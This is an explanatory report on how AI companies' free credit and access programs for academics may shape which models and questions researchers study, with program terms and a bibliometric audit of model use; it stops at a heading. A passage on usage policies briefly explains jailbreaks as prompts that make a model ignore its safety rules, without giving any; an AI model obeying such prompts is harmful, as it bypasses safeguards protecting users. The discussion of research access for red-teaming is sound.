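# How developer credit programs steer which AI models and questions academics study

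## What are developer credit programs, and what would it mean for them to steer research?

Several companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let some academic researchers use those models for free. They usually give researchers API credits, which are a prepaid balance that can be spent only on models the company serves. A credit program is an ongoing scheme through which a company gives these credits, or free accounts, to researchers who apply.

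The programs matter because so much research now runs on commercial models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, found that nearly half of the papers published since 2023 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, use a model from one of those three companies. Free credits may have contributed to this, or they may have gone mostly to people who would have used the same models anyway.

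### How a researcher reaches a model, and who pays

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned. Only some developers publish their models' weights.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its provider runs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as taking in text, putting it through a hidden procedure and returning text. Most people use it through a chat page. A researcher who wants to ask five thousand questions uses an API, or application programming interface, which lets the researcher's own code send requests to the company's computers and collect the replies. The few lines of sample code in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini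 for Research* name a model, send the question "How large is the universe?" and print the answer. A researcher can run an experiment by looping that code over a list of questions.

OpenAI bills by the token, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Researchers pay for both the tokens they send (input) and those the model produces (output). Some models also produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI leaves out of the visible answer but bills as output. A one-word reply can therefore be billed for many more tokens than the researcher sees.

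Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a researcher sends the model 5,000 questions of 300 words each, and it uses 1,500 tokens on each reply, including reasoning. The 2 million input tokens cost $16 and the 7.5 million output tokens cost $300, for a total of $316. An award of $1,000, a common size, pays for about three such runs, but a careful study would also repeat the test with reworded questions and on other models.

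With an open-weight model, the researcher downloads the weights and runs them on a university's machines or rented ones. The developer charges nothing, but the hardware costs money and someone has to maintain it. (Some companies also serve open-weight models through APIs, so an API bill does not by itself mean that a model is closed.) In exchange, the researcher gets a model that stays the same, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, nobody can remotely withdraw or alter locally stored weights. Developers do change closed models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which scores moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models.

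Credits make one company's models free up to a limit, without changing the price of any alternative. Most of the suspicion that credits steer research is based on this price difference.

### Why developers give credits away

The companies' stated reasons fall roughly into two groups, safety and science. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers support for work on responsible deployment, reducing risks and AI's effects on society, and says the company is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional backing. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the program aims to "lower the barrier to entry" for work on safety topics the company considers high priority. The announcement of Anthropic's *AI for Science program* presents credits as a way to speed up scientific discovery, especially in biology.

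OpenAI's largest offer provides accounts rather than credits. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promises free access to 100,000 researchers through 2027 and denies wanting to decide which scientific problems deserve attention. It also says it expects their feedback to show where its models fall short, which would benefit the company. Free samples also tend to win customers, and doctoral students go on to jobs where they choose suppliers. The companies do not give this as a reason in their program terms, and nothing public shows how much it influences them.

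Some researchers need help paying for access to AI models. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists call access to the best models a potentially substantial burden for junior researchers and note that API use can cost much more than a subscription. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes a gray market in discounted access partly to prices that companies set with business customers in mind and partly to regional restrictions.

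### Steering is a difference, concentration is a level

Credit programs steer research when they change which models or questions academics study. A field can be highly concentrated, with a large share of papers using a few companies' models, without any steering. Researchers may choose a model because it performs best, because reviewers ask for it, because their laboratory has no hardware of its own, or because hundreds of millions of people use it, which makes its faults matter more.

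Let *S*₁ be the share of papers in a given year that use company A's models, and *S*₀ the share that would have used them had company A given no credits. Steering toward A's models is *S*₁ − *S*₀. Researchers can estimate *S*₁ by reading papers, but they cannot observe *S*₀.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers and 60 of them use A's models, 30 with the help of credits. If all 30 groups would otherwise have paid for access, *S*₀ is also 60% and the steering is zero, even though half of the papers on A's models used credits. If 10 of the 30 would have used another developer's open-weight model, *S*₀ is 50% and the steering is ten percentage points. If those 10 groups instead could not have done their studies without credits, the field would have published 90 papers, 50 of them on A's models, and *S*₀ would be about 56%. Credits would still raise A's share by about four points, but without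 reducing the number of papers on other models.

In one of the last two cases, the credits displaced research on other models, while in the other they added research that nobody else was going to pay for. The two look identical in a count of published papers but call for quite different judgments. Much of the disagreement about these programs is about how often each happens.

### Selection, redirection and exclusion

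Credits could produce such a difference by three routes.

Selection happens when a program funds some projects and not others. Suppose two doctoral students without a budget apply for a company's credits. One wants to measure how often the company's model flatters its users, and the other wants to check whether the company counts tokens correctly when it bills. If the company funds only the flattery study, the billing study never happens, even though neither student has changed their plan. The criteria of real programs allow this kind of selection. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the program's "objectives and research priorities". When Anthropic awards science credits, it considers, among other things, how valuable its own model would be to the proposed use, which puts projects better suited to a rival's model at a disadvantage.

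Redirection happens earlier, while the applicant is still planning the study. Suppose a sociologist plans to compare how six models, most of them open-weight, describe rural poverty. She reads a company's list of preferred topics and rewrites the plan as a study of fairness in that company's model. Outsiders would find this change very hard to see because her application is sincere. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe a related pressure on researchers who test models for dangerous flaws. These researchers may choose milder attacks because they are unsure how companies or colleagues will react. The observation comes from informal conversations among people in the field, so it shows that some researchers feel this pressure but not how common it is. It also concerns fear of reprisal more than hope of credits.

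Exclusion occurs when a program's terms rule out some work. For example, a security group with an award might want to test whether fine-tuning, a little further training, would remove a model's safety behavior. If the credits don't cover fine-tuning, the group might drop the experiment. Anthropic's program for safety researchers excludes fine-tuning and nonpublic models, and award holders must still follow the company's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models.

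Usage policies can exclude some research, but they bind paying customers as well as credit recipients. If a policy would also have forbidden a test that a researcher paid for herself, she loses nothing by being unable to run it with credits. Such a rule counts as steering by credits only when the award draws a researcher away from a setting where the test was possible, such as an open-weight model running on the lab's own computers.

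### What might move

Credits could most obviously steer which model a paper studies, since they can only be spent with the developer that issued them. They don't necessarily lead researchers to replace one model with another, because many papers compare several models and researchers may add the one they can use for free. Bibliometric evidence, meaning counts drawn from many papers, can show which models papers use and how that changes over time, but attributing a change to credits also requires knowing who received them.

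Credit programs might also steer researchers' questions toward the topics a company lists. The effect depends partly on how strictly the company keeps to its list. OpenAI calls the questions in its application portal illustrative and invites proposals on others, while Anthropic restricts its safety credits to safety and alignment. A match between a company's list and the topics of published papers would prove little, because companies also take their topics from what researchers already find important. Better evidence would come from comparing how recipients' topics changed after an award with how topics changed among similar researchers who received none.

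Method is easier to overlook. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how far it reaches into a system:

- With **black-box** access a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs. That is enough for test sets and for many attempts to trick the model.
- **Grey-box** access adds some internal information, for instance the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
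- **White-box** access opens the whole system, weights included, so that researchers can trace how a behavior arises inside it or retrain it.
- **Outside-the-box** access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds time as a further dimension of access for people who test models for dangerous abilities. API credits buy black-box access and sometimes limited grey-box access. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is enough to show that a behavior can occur or to generate solutions that can be checked, but not to study a model's internal mechanisms. They say it would be suitable for measuring and comparing models only if the provider fixed versions and let researchers separate the language model from the filters and hidden instructions around it. This separation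 is a practical problem because Anthropic, for example, routes many biology and cybersecurity questions addressed to Fable 5.2 to less capable models.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* lists how its models work "mechanistically" among its especially important research directions, but the access it subsidizes does not expose the internal workings of the closed models. If credits draw researchers from open-weight models to closed ones, they could unintentionally shift a field from studying models' internals to studying their responses to prompts. Researchers could detect such a shift by counting the methods used in papers and recording who had credits.

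Finally, credits could influence a paper's conclusions, even if no company demands a favorable result. A researcher who hopes for a second award may soften a criticism or leave a dull but damaging finding unpublished. OpenAI welcomes publications on its API and wants outsiders to examine weaknesses and bias in its models. Testing for this influence would require comparing findings on the same question from funded and unfunded groups, including unpublished findings. Counting the models that papers study would not show whether it exists.

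### The case for subsidized scrutiny

Defenders of credit programs can accept much of this and still think the programs are worth having, because scrutiny paid for by the company is better than none. If a model serves hundreds of millions of people, somebody outside the company should test it, and testing an open-weight substitute won't show how that product behaves. On this view, some concentration of research is desirable because models that reach more people should get more attention. Without the credits, they argue, poorer universities would stop testing, while the company and a few rich laboratories would carry on.

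Longpre and colleagues supply much of the argument for outside testing. Independent researchers found that safeguards failed in less widely used languages, and that customers could undo safety training through the fine-tuning services companies sold. A developer's own staff may be too few and too alike to anticipate the problems a worldwide public will run into. But Longpre and colleagues also call researcher access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because they suspect favoritism in who gets admitted. One can therefore value outside testing and still think credits are a poor way to pay for it.

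Both the criticism that credit programs steer research and the defense that they add scrutiny depend on what award holders would have done without the credits, which can't be observed. The programs add scrutiny if most would have done nothing, but if most would have studied something else, the added scrutiny displaces that work. Asking applicants about their fallback plans would give only weak evidence, since people who want credits have a reason to say they cannot manage without them. A company could do better by comparing applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed, or by choosing at random among equally good proposals and following both groups' papers. Failing that, researchers can look to natural experiments, in which an outside event makes a research tool free for some people and not for others.

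The records needed to make such comparisons for AI credits are mostly not public. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, coded the published terms of ten academic access programs open on 19 September 2026, some run by universities or public bodies, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which grades the company on what it discloses, gave it no point for its credit program because OpenAI had not published its criteria for choosing recipients or a policy on the timing of decisions. No study found so far links credit awards to the models researchers choose. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with papers' acknowledgments, where authors often thank their funders, and matching them to the models each paper used. This could be done without the companies' help and would identify many of the recipients, but it would not show what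 they would have studied without the credits.

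## What do the programs pay for, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI and Anthropic each run one program for researchers who study AI models and another for scientists who use the models as tools. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program fund work on how models behave, fail and affect society. Anthropic's AI for Science program and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers serve scientists such as biologists sorting genetic data or physicists writing simulation code.

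| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science | OpenAI ChatGPT for Academic Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | $1,000 in API credits; more in rare cases | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months |
| **Topics or fields** | Alignment, fairness, societal impact, interdisciplinary research, interpretability, misuse, robustness, other | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Mostly biology at first; other sciences too since August 2026 | Biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, physics |
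| **Models** | Any publicly available OpenAI model | Standard Claude models | Standard Claude models; Opus-class only for biology and chemistry | Models in ChatGPT, within the award's usage limits |
| **Review** | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month | First Monday of each month, plus special calls | Rounds: a lottery in August 2026, first come, first served in November |
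| **Left out** | Unreleased models; unsupported countries; people with no research affiliation | Unreleased models; fine-tuning; unsupported countries; all other research fields | Unreleased models; fine-tuning; projects that fail a biosecurity check | Other fields; students applying alone; people with no recent publication |

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program still appears to be open. OpenAI reopened it in February 2025 after revising it, and R&D World, a trade magazine, listed it among the company's current offers in July 2026. OpenAI was still inviting applications in August 2026 and has announced no closure since. It reviews applications in four months of the year, including December.

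The amounts offered through AI for Science have changed quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $20,000 over six months. The technology news site DIGIT reported a separate call for up to 50 projects built around Claude Science, Anthropic's app for researchers, with up to $30,000 in credits per project. In August Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* set the limit at $50,000 per project.

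### Studying a model and using one

When OpenAI pays for a study of bias in its own model, the credits help determine whose product gets examined. A chemist who uses a free ChatGPT account to write analysis code is still writing a paper about chemistry. Free accounts might change which assistant chemists rely on, and might draw them toward problems the assistant handles well, but they do little to help outsiders scrutinize OpenAI.

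Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) made a similar point when the program began. OpenAI had designed it for science and mathematics broadly, and it did not address a central request from people who study AI itself for access to model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* raised a different concern, that scientific fields could come to depend on OpenAI's tools and later bring the company revenue from commercial research. This is speculation about what OpenAI stands to gain, but it applies more to using models as research tools than to a $1,000 award for testing a model.

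The division has exceptions. Computer scientists can apply to both programs for scientists, and among the projects Anthropic suggests to rare disease researchers is testing how well models handle rare disease tasks, including where they fail.

A scientist who wants to use Claude can request fifty times as much credit as a researcher studying Claude's safety normally receives. Some of this difference may reflect cost, since reading thousands of case reports takes more tokens than answering a short test. But a safety study can be expensive too, especially if it follows a model through long tasks, and the standard award would cover little of that expense. The companies also support safety research in other ways. OpenAI (2026), for example, started a fellowship for outside safety researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

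### Who gets an award

The four programs select researchers very differently. For ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, OpenAI selects mainly by field and career stage. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and must have published in one of seven fields in the past three years. In August 2026 the University of Oklahoma (2026) told its staff that the published work had to be on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, three online archives used mostly in the natural sciences, mathematics and computing. Students could not apply, but an approved researcher could invite them to join.

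A historian or psychologist therefore has no obvious way to qualify unless their work also falls under one of the seven fields. If they want to study AI, they can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for which OpenAI specifically mentions philosophy, cognitive science and sociolinguistics. The program awards at most $1,000 in credits.

Within the seven fields, OpenAI has left much of the selection to a lottery or to who applies first. By August 10, it had more than 13,000 applications representing up to 65,000 seats, because each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. It held a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats, enough for 2,000 full teams of five. OpenAI then announced 50,000 more grants on a first-come, first-served basis and doubled the program's overall target to 200,000 researchers (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). The new grants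 are smaller. Each pilot grant gave five people accounts roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, while each November grant gives three people the more limited Plus version. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), OpenAI explained that most pilot participants would have stayed within the Plus limits.

A lottery or a queue gives a company little opportunity to favor one physicist's question over another's. This supports OpenAI's statement that it doesn't want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention, at least within the fields it admits, but OpenAI still chooses those fields.

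Anthropic uses much more judgment in selecting projects for AI for Science. It considers a project's scientific merit, how useful Claude would be to it, and the team's credentials in both its subject and AI. Asking about experience with AI is reasonable, but doing so favors people who already use AI models and might have used Claude anyway.

The program is also one of the few whose awards can be compared with the company's stated preferences. When Anthropic launched AI for Science in May 2025, it said it was particularly interested in complex biological systems, genetic data, drug discovery and agricultural productivity. In August 2026 it reported that it had so far "largely supported" scientists in the biological sciences. The awards matched the stated preference, but this doesn't show that reviewers turned down good physics proposals. The announcement may have discouraged physicists from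 applying, or biologists may have had more uses for Claude. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of applications by field, which would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic tells applicants for its safety credits much less about how it chooses. It doesn't say on its program page which topics it considers high priority. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason, doesn't explain refusals and contacts only successful applicants. This is partly because it receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a single week. But an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the problem was the topic, the method or the number of competitors.

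OpenAI promises to email every applicant to the Researcher Access Program after the review. Applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and OpenAI ties the credits to that affiliation. A doctoral student who changes universities cannot take the remaining balance and has to apply again.

The effect of selection depends heavily on the acceptance rate. If 2,000 people apply in a month and a company accepts 1,800, its preferences can't change the overall mix of research much, but they could matter a great deal if it accepts only 40. Neither company publishes the acceptance rate for its program on the study of AI.

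### Topic lists and themed calls

Credit programs are most likely to redirect research when a company tells researchers in advance what it wants to fund. Anthropic (2026) did this in July, when it called for work on rare genetic diseases and offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months. It said that projects had been more productive when several award holders worked on related questions and exchanged tips, and that it planned more themed calls. It also suggested specific projects, such as ranking possible links between diseases that share a gene, or drafting the documents that regulators require before a drug trial.

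Anthropic described the call as a way to bring AI's benefits to areas where they "might not emerge naturally through market forces", so it was openly trying to get more people to do this work. Many people who worry about companies influencing research would probably welcome more attention to neglected diseases, even if a company steered researchers toward them.

The call may not have redirected many researchers. Anthropic announced it on July 20 and closed applications on August 2. Two weeks is enough time to rewrite a proposal but not to move into rare disease research, so most successful applicants were probably already working on something close to it. If themed calls become regular, researchers will have more reason to plan for them.

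The Researcher Access Program exerts weaker pressure on which questions academics study. OpenAI asks for research on how people could misuse its systems, how to judge whether models represent different groups fairly, and how AI affects society. Research on these topics could easily embarrass the company. OpenAI also welcomes other questions, and its form includes an "Other" category, so almost any serious research question about language models seems to fit.

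This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI funds only convenient topics, but it is less convincing about how researchers frame their questions. Many of OpenAI's examples concern making models better or helping developers release them responsibly. Under fairness, for instance, OpenAI asks how to improve language models so that they support fairness in particular settings. None of the examples is about whether a company should sell a given system at all, or who should pay when it causes harm. An applicant could propose either question under societal impact, but someone trying to please the reviewers might choose one closer to the examples. How often this happens is unknown.

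The topics on the list have hardly changed, which is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't use it to direct research. If it did, the topics would probably change with the company's needs. An older list survives in OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, where the sample wording for disclosing AI use still refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020. Six of the seven topics there remain in the current list, with many of the same sentences. OpenAI has dropped "model exploration", which covered models' limitations, linguistic properties and commonsense reasoning, and added societal impact.

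OpenAI took the same general approach in an application form that predates the current portal. It asked applicants for research questions, any hypotheses, a short design, a timeline and a budget, and welcomed questions outside the priority areas. OpenAI replied only to applicants it selected.

OpenAI's interests have since changed. Its 2026 safety fellowship prioritizes, among other areas, "agentic oversight", which means supervising AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and safety methods that protect privacy. The credit program's list includes neither, but still has few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. This looks more like incomplete revision than an active attempt to set the field's agenda. Reviewers could still apply newer priorities when choosing proposals, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

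Anthropic has changed how researchers apply to its safety program more than which subjects the program covers. It used to ask alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) to email two or three sentences about their plan, with links to their most relevant alignment work. It promised to respond within a few business days. It substantially revised the program in July 2024, and applicants now fill in a form, wait for the monthly review and may never hear back. The current terms cover AI safety as well as alignment.

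Anthropic doesn't list its high-priority topics on the program page, so applicants may try to infer them from the company's own research. This could change what people propose more than OpenAI's broad list does, since the safest choice is to propose something Anthropic already works on. This is an inference from the terms, and applicants' proposals are not public.

### What award holders may not do

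The usage policies matter most to researchers who do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They may use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. To the company, this research can look exactly like abuse.

Anthropic's usage policy applies to award holders, and the company takes action when an organization's prompts break the policy at more than a certain rate. In a jailbreak study, nearly every prompt might break it. Anthropic also recommends that research groups with many members share a single organization account, so one person's red-teaming could put everyone else's access at risk. Anthropic doesn't say whether this has happened.

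Anthropic offers two alternatives. People who focus on jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding safety flaws in its models. Researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and if the company agrees, it labels their account accordingly.

Neither alternative fits everyone. A bug bounty suits someone who wants to find a new way to break Claude, but it is less suited to a sociologist who wants to measure how often ordinary requests for medical advice produce dangerous answers, or to a team comparing safeguards across six companies. The other alternative requires knowing someone at Anthropic, and a doctoral student at a small university probably doesn't. It also gives the most freedom to attack the model to the researchers with the closest ties to the company.

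OpenAI's position is more awkward because it invites red-teaming proposals. A researcher can win credits for a study of misuse and then lose access for carrying it out. In its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Researchers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal. The program's FAQ includes a question from a researcher who suspects that their work got them banned, which suggests that OpenAI has at least anticipated the problem. Neither company says how many award holders it has warned or suspended. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose is meant to protect this kind of testing.

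As of August 2026, Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models. Its stronger Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers might also help someone cause harm, so the field that AI for Science has supported most could not use some of the company's best models. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate program, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. The rare disease call also offered possible exemptions for projects that might trigger Anthropic's automatic biology filters.

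Expiry dates also exclude some work. OpenAI's credits last a year, and OpenAI does not extend them, though researchers can apply again. A year is enough for most experiments, but a researcher tracking how a closed model's behavior changes over several years would have to keep winning new awards or find other funding before the first award ran out.

The restrictions on publishing are much lighter. The policy OpenAI asks applicants to read does not require them to submit papers for approval or delay publication. OpenAI does ask them to report safety and security problems immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program. It also says it may promote some research and that, for publications on security or misuse, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". This could mean fixing a reported flaw, but the wording is vague enough that a cautious researcher might worry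 about losing access.

OpenAI's rules for social media are stricter than those for research papers. People who post a model's output should check it by hand, label it clearly as AI-generated and avoid anything that might offend others. A researcher who finds that a model produces racist jokes could therefore publish the finding but might break the rules by posting examples to announce it. The rules apply to all users. Much of the page that sets them out dates from the time of GPT-3, so it is unclear how strictly OpenAI enforces them now.

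### What the companies report about their awards

The two programs that fund the study of AI reveal the least about their awards. Anthropic says roughly how many people apply but not how many succeed. OpenAI gives neither number for the Researcher Access Program. Neither company publishes a list of recipients, the topics of accepted and rejected proposals, the total value of the credits or the papers that resulted. Without some of this information, outsiders cannot check whether the projects OpenAI funds cover as wide a range as its list of topics.

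Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) mentions hundreds of AI for Science projects across biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics, and highlights 20 partner organizations. But Anthropic chose which partners to highlight, so they are not a representative sample of its awards.

OpenAI has released the most information about its ChatGPT accounts. According to EconoTimes, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries joined between July and mid-November. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* studied more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT and found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. The tool may therefore influence which questions scientists pursue, even when the company has no say in their projects. Participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, but OpenAI did not compare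 them with a group working without it.

Because the August lottery chose recipients at random, comparing the later papers of winners and losers could show whether free accounts changed the tools they used or the topics they studied. The comparison would have to be fairly quick, because people who lost in August could apply again in later rounds, and some will have bought a subscription. It would also reveal more about science done with AI than about research on AI. OpenAI has the application records and says it may combine them with public data to study how people use ChatGPT. Since the company has replaced the lottery with a queue, the August applicants may be the only group for which this comparison is possible.

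## Which companies' models do academic papers use?

The companies say little about their awards, so outsiders have to start by counting the models used in published papers. About two-thirds of papers at the main language processing conferences now use a closed model, and nearly all of those use at least one from OpenAI. Even more papers use open-weight models, and many use both. Counts for other sciences are quite different, partly because those fields need other kinds of models and partly because researchers have counted model use differently.

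### How the main audit worked

The most detailed count comes from Dong and colleagues, who collected 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology published between 2018 and June 2026. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to list every model that each paper's authors had run, based on the paper's text without its bibliography.

"Run" includes sending questions to a model through an API, training it further, building a new system on top of it, and testing it only as a comparison. It doesn't include a passing remark in an introduction that models like GPT-4 have changed the field. For each model on its list, Gemma had to quote a short passage that named the model and showed the authors using it, which made invented entries less likely and easier to spot.

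Dong and colleagues' audit collected almost 690,000 mentions of models. They merged different spellings of the same name and used fixed rules to sort the names into groups. These included closed large language models, open-weight large language models, and a separate group for BERT and its relatives, the smaller language models that dominated the field before ChatGPT. Researchers can download the BERT models too, but the audit doesn't count them as open-weight large language models.

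To check the results, the team compared Gemma's lists with the original text of a varied sample of 100 papers. The lists contained 425 models, and their average accuracy was 94.6%. The team then repeated the whole extraction with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which agreed with Gemma 96.7% of the time. These are good results, but comparing a list with a paper catches wrongly included models more reliably than missing ones. Two language models could also overlook the same mention.

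Each paper counts once for each type of model, however many models of that type it runs. Otherwise, a paper comparing 40 models would outweigh dozens of papers that each use one. But spending $5 to add GPT-4o to a comparison counts the same as spending $5,000 to study it. The audit therefore shows how many papers use a company's models, but not how much those papers depend on them.

### OpenAI's lead among closed models

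Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 19,619 of them, Google's in 4,793 and Anthropic's in 3,383. These figures overlap because a paper that tests GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude counts toward all three companies.

Only 956 of the 20,575 papers used no OpenAI model, so at least 80% of the papers that used Google's closed models, and at least 72% of those that used Anthropic's, also used OpenAI's. But at least 12,399 papers, or 60% of the total, used OpenAI's models and neither Google's nor Anthropic's. That minimum assumes no paper used both Google's and Anthropic's.

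OpenAI's models seem to be the default in this field, and papers use Google's and Anthropic's models more often alongside OpenAI's than instead of them. This is consistent with free credits leading researchers to add a model more often than replace one, but the audit has no data on credit awards, so it can't test this.

The gap is just as large for individual models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each appeared in about 6,500 papers, while the most popular Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared in 972. Closed models from all other commercial providers together appeared in 1,716 papers, including 566 that used Alibaba's.

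Dong and colleagues worry that much of what the field believes about language models actually describes one company's products. For example, if OpenAI's safety filters make its models refuse a certain kind of question, many papers could report those refusals as typical of language models in general. A paper that also tests other companies' models is less likely to make this mistake, but most papers that used a closed model from these companies used only OpenAI's. OpenAI's lead has several possible explanations besides credits, including its early start.

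### The faster rise of open-weight models

The number of papers using closed models might suggest that open-weight models are disappearing from research. At the field's three main conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), the opposite has happened:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used an open-weight large language model** | 23% | 67% | 82% | 88% |
| **Used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic** | 33% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
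| **Used BERT or a similar model** | 82% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| **Number of papers** | 2,430 | 3,139 | 4,955 | 2,650 |

Closed models overtook only BERT and its relatives. The share of papers using closed models nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and then leveled off, while the share using open-weight models kept rising. The number of papers using closed models still grew, from about 1,900 in 2024 to 3,200 in 2025, mostly because the conferences accepted many more papers. The share may not have leveled off everywhere. At TACL, a journal in the same field, it rose from 60% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, although TACL had published only 34 papers in 2026 when the audit ended.

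Of the 2026 conference papers, 65% used closed models and 88% used open-weight ones, so at least half used both. At most about 12% used a closed model and no open-weight one. Credits have clearly not driven open-weight models out of this field, but they could have slowed the rise of open-weight models, since nobody knows how quickly these would have spread without credits.

Researchers may also use the two types of model for different purposes. The open-weight models they use are mostly small. Models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) account for 44% of the mentions where the size is known. A group might train a small open-weight model for its main experiment and use GPT-4o for comparison or to grade the answers. Dong and colleagues didn't record what each model was used for, so a paper that uses both types may depend mainly on one.

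Papers that use open-weight models also concentrate on a few companies. Of the 22,883 papers in the whole audit that used an open-weight large language model, 15,126 (66%) used one from Meta, mostly from its Llama family. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 8,788, Mistral AI's in 5,359, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. Meta's share is well below OpenAI's 95% among papers using closed models, but it is still high for models that anyone can download. Evidently, researchers can concentrate on a few companies' models even without API credits.

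### Which universities and countries use them

A few companies can supply most of the models while use spreads to more and more universities. To measure that spread, Dong and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists often use to describe inequality of income. It is 0 when every institution has an equal share of the use and approaches 1 when a single institution has nearly all of it. The formula compares every institution with every other:

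*G* = Σ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*m*)

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the numbers of papers in which two institutions used a given type of model, *n* is the number of institutions, and *m* is the average number of papers per institution. (When authors from several universities write a paper together, each university gets a fraction of it.)

Suppose four universities publish 1, 1, 2 and 6 papers using closed models. The differences between the six possible pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair in both directions, giving 32. The average is 2.5 papers, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5, or 80, and the Gini index is 32/80, or 0.4. If one university published all ten papers, the index would be 0.75, the maximum for four universities. With thousands of universities, the maximum is very close to 1.

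For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.83 in 2026. It remains high because some universities publish far more papers than others. The index for BERT and its relatives, which are small and free to download, has stayed near 0.81 since 2018, so closed models are now almost as widely spread. Small open-weight models reached about the same level as closed ones. The index for the largest open-weight models, those with more than 70 billion parameters, was still 0.90, probably because few universities have the hardware to run them.

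This index measures inequality between universities, not between AI companies. It would be 0 if every university used only OpenAI's models and used them equally. A program that gave OpenAI credits to poorer universities could therefore make access more equal while making research more dependent on OpenAI.

Use also differs by country. Among the 20 countries and regions that contributed most to the audit, the share of papers since 2023 that used a closed model ranged from 25% in France to 64% in Singapore. The United States and China were both at about 56%. Only Japan, Switzerland, Brazil and Taiwan used closed models more than open-weight ones.

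Dong and colleagues also tested whether richer countries use different models, comparing 45 to 59 countries each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had, on average, 32% higher GDP per person. For closed models, the difference was 14%, but the uncertainty range included zero. For BERT and its relatives, a share ten points higher was associated with 26% lower GDP per person.

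Dong and colleagues conclude that, among the newer models, closed ones have the weakest link with a country's wealth, and suggest that this is because a paid API requires no local hardware. This explanation is reasonable and, if correct, favors credits, since they would remove the remaining cost. But the evidence for it is weak. In 2024 the link with wealth was stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones (26.5% against 20.4%), and a few dozen countries over three years provide too little data to establish which is more accessible. None of these figures shows that using a certain model makes a country richer.

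### When a company retires a model

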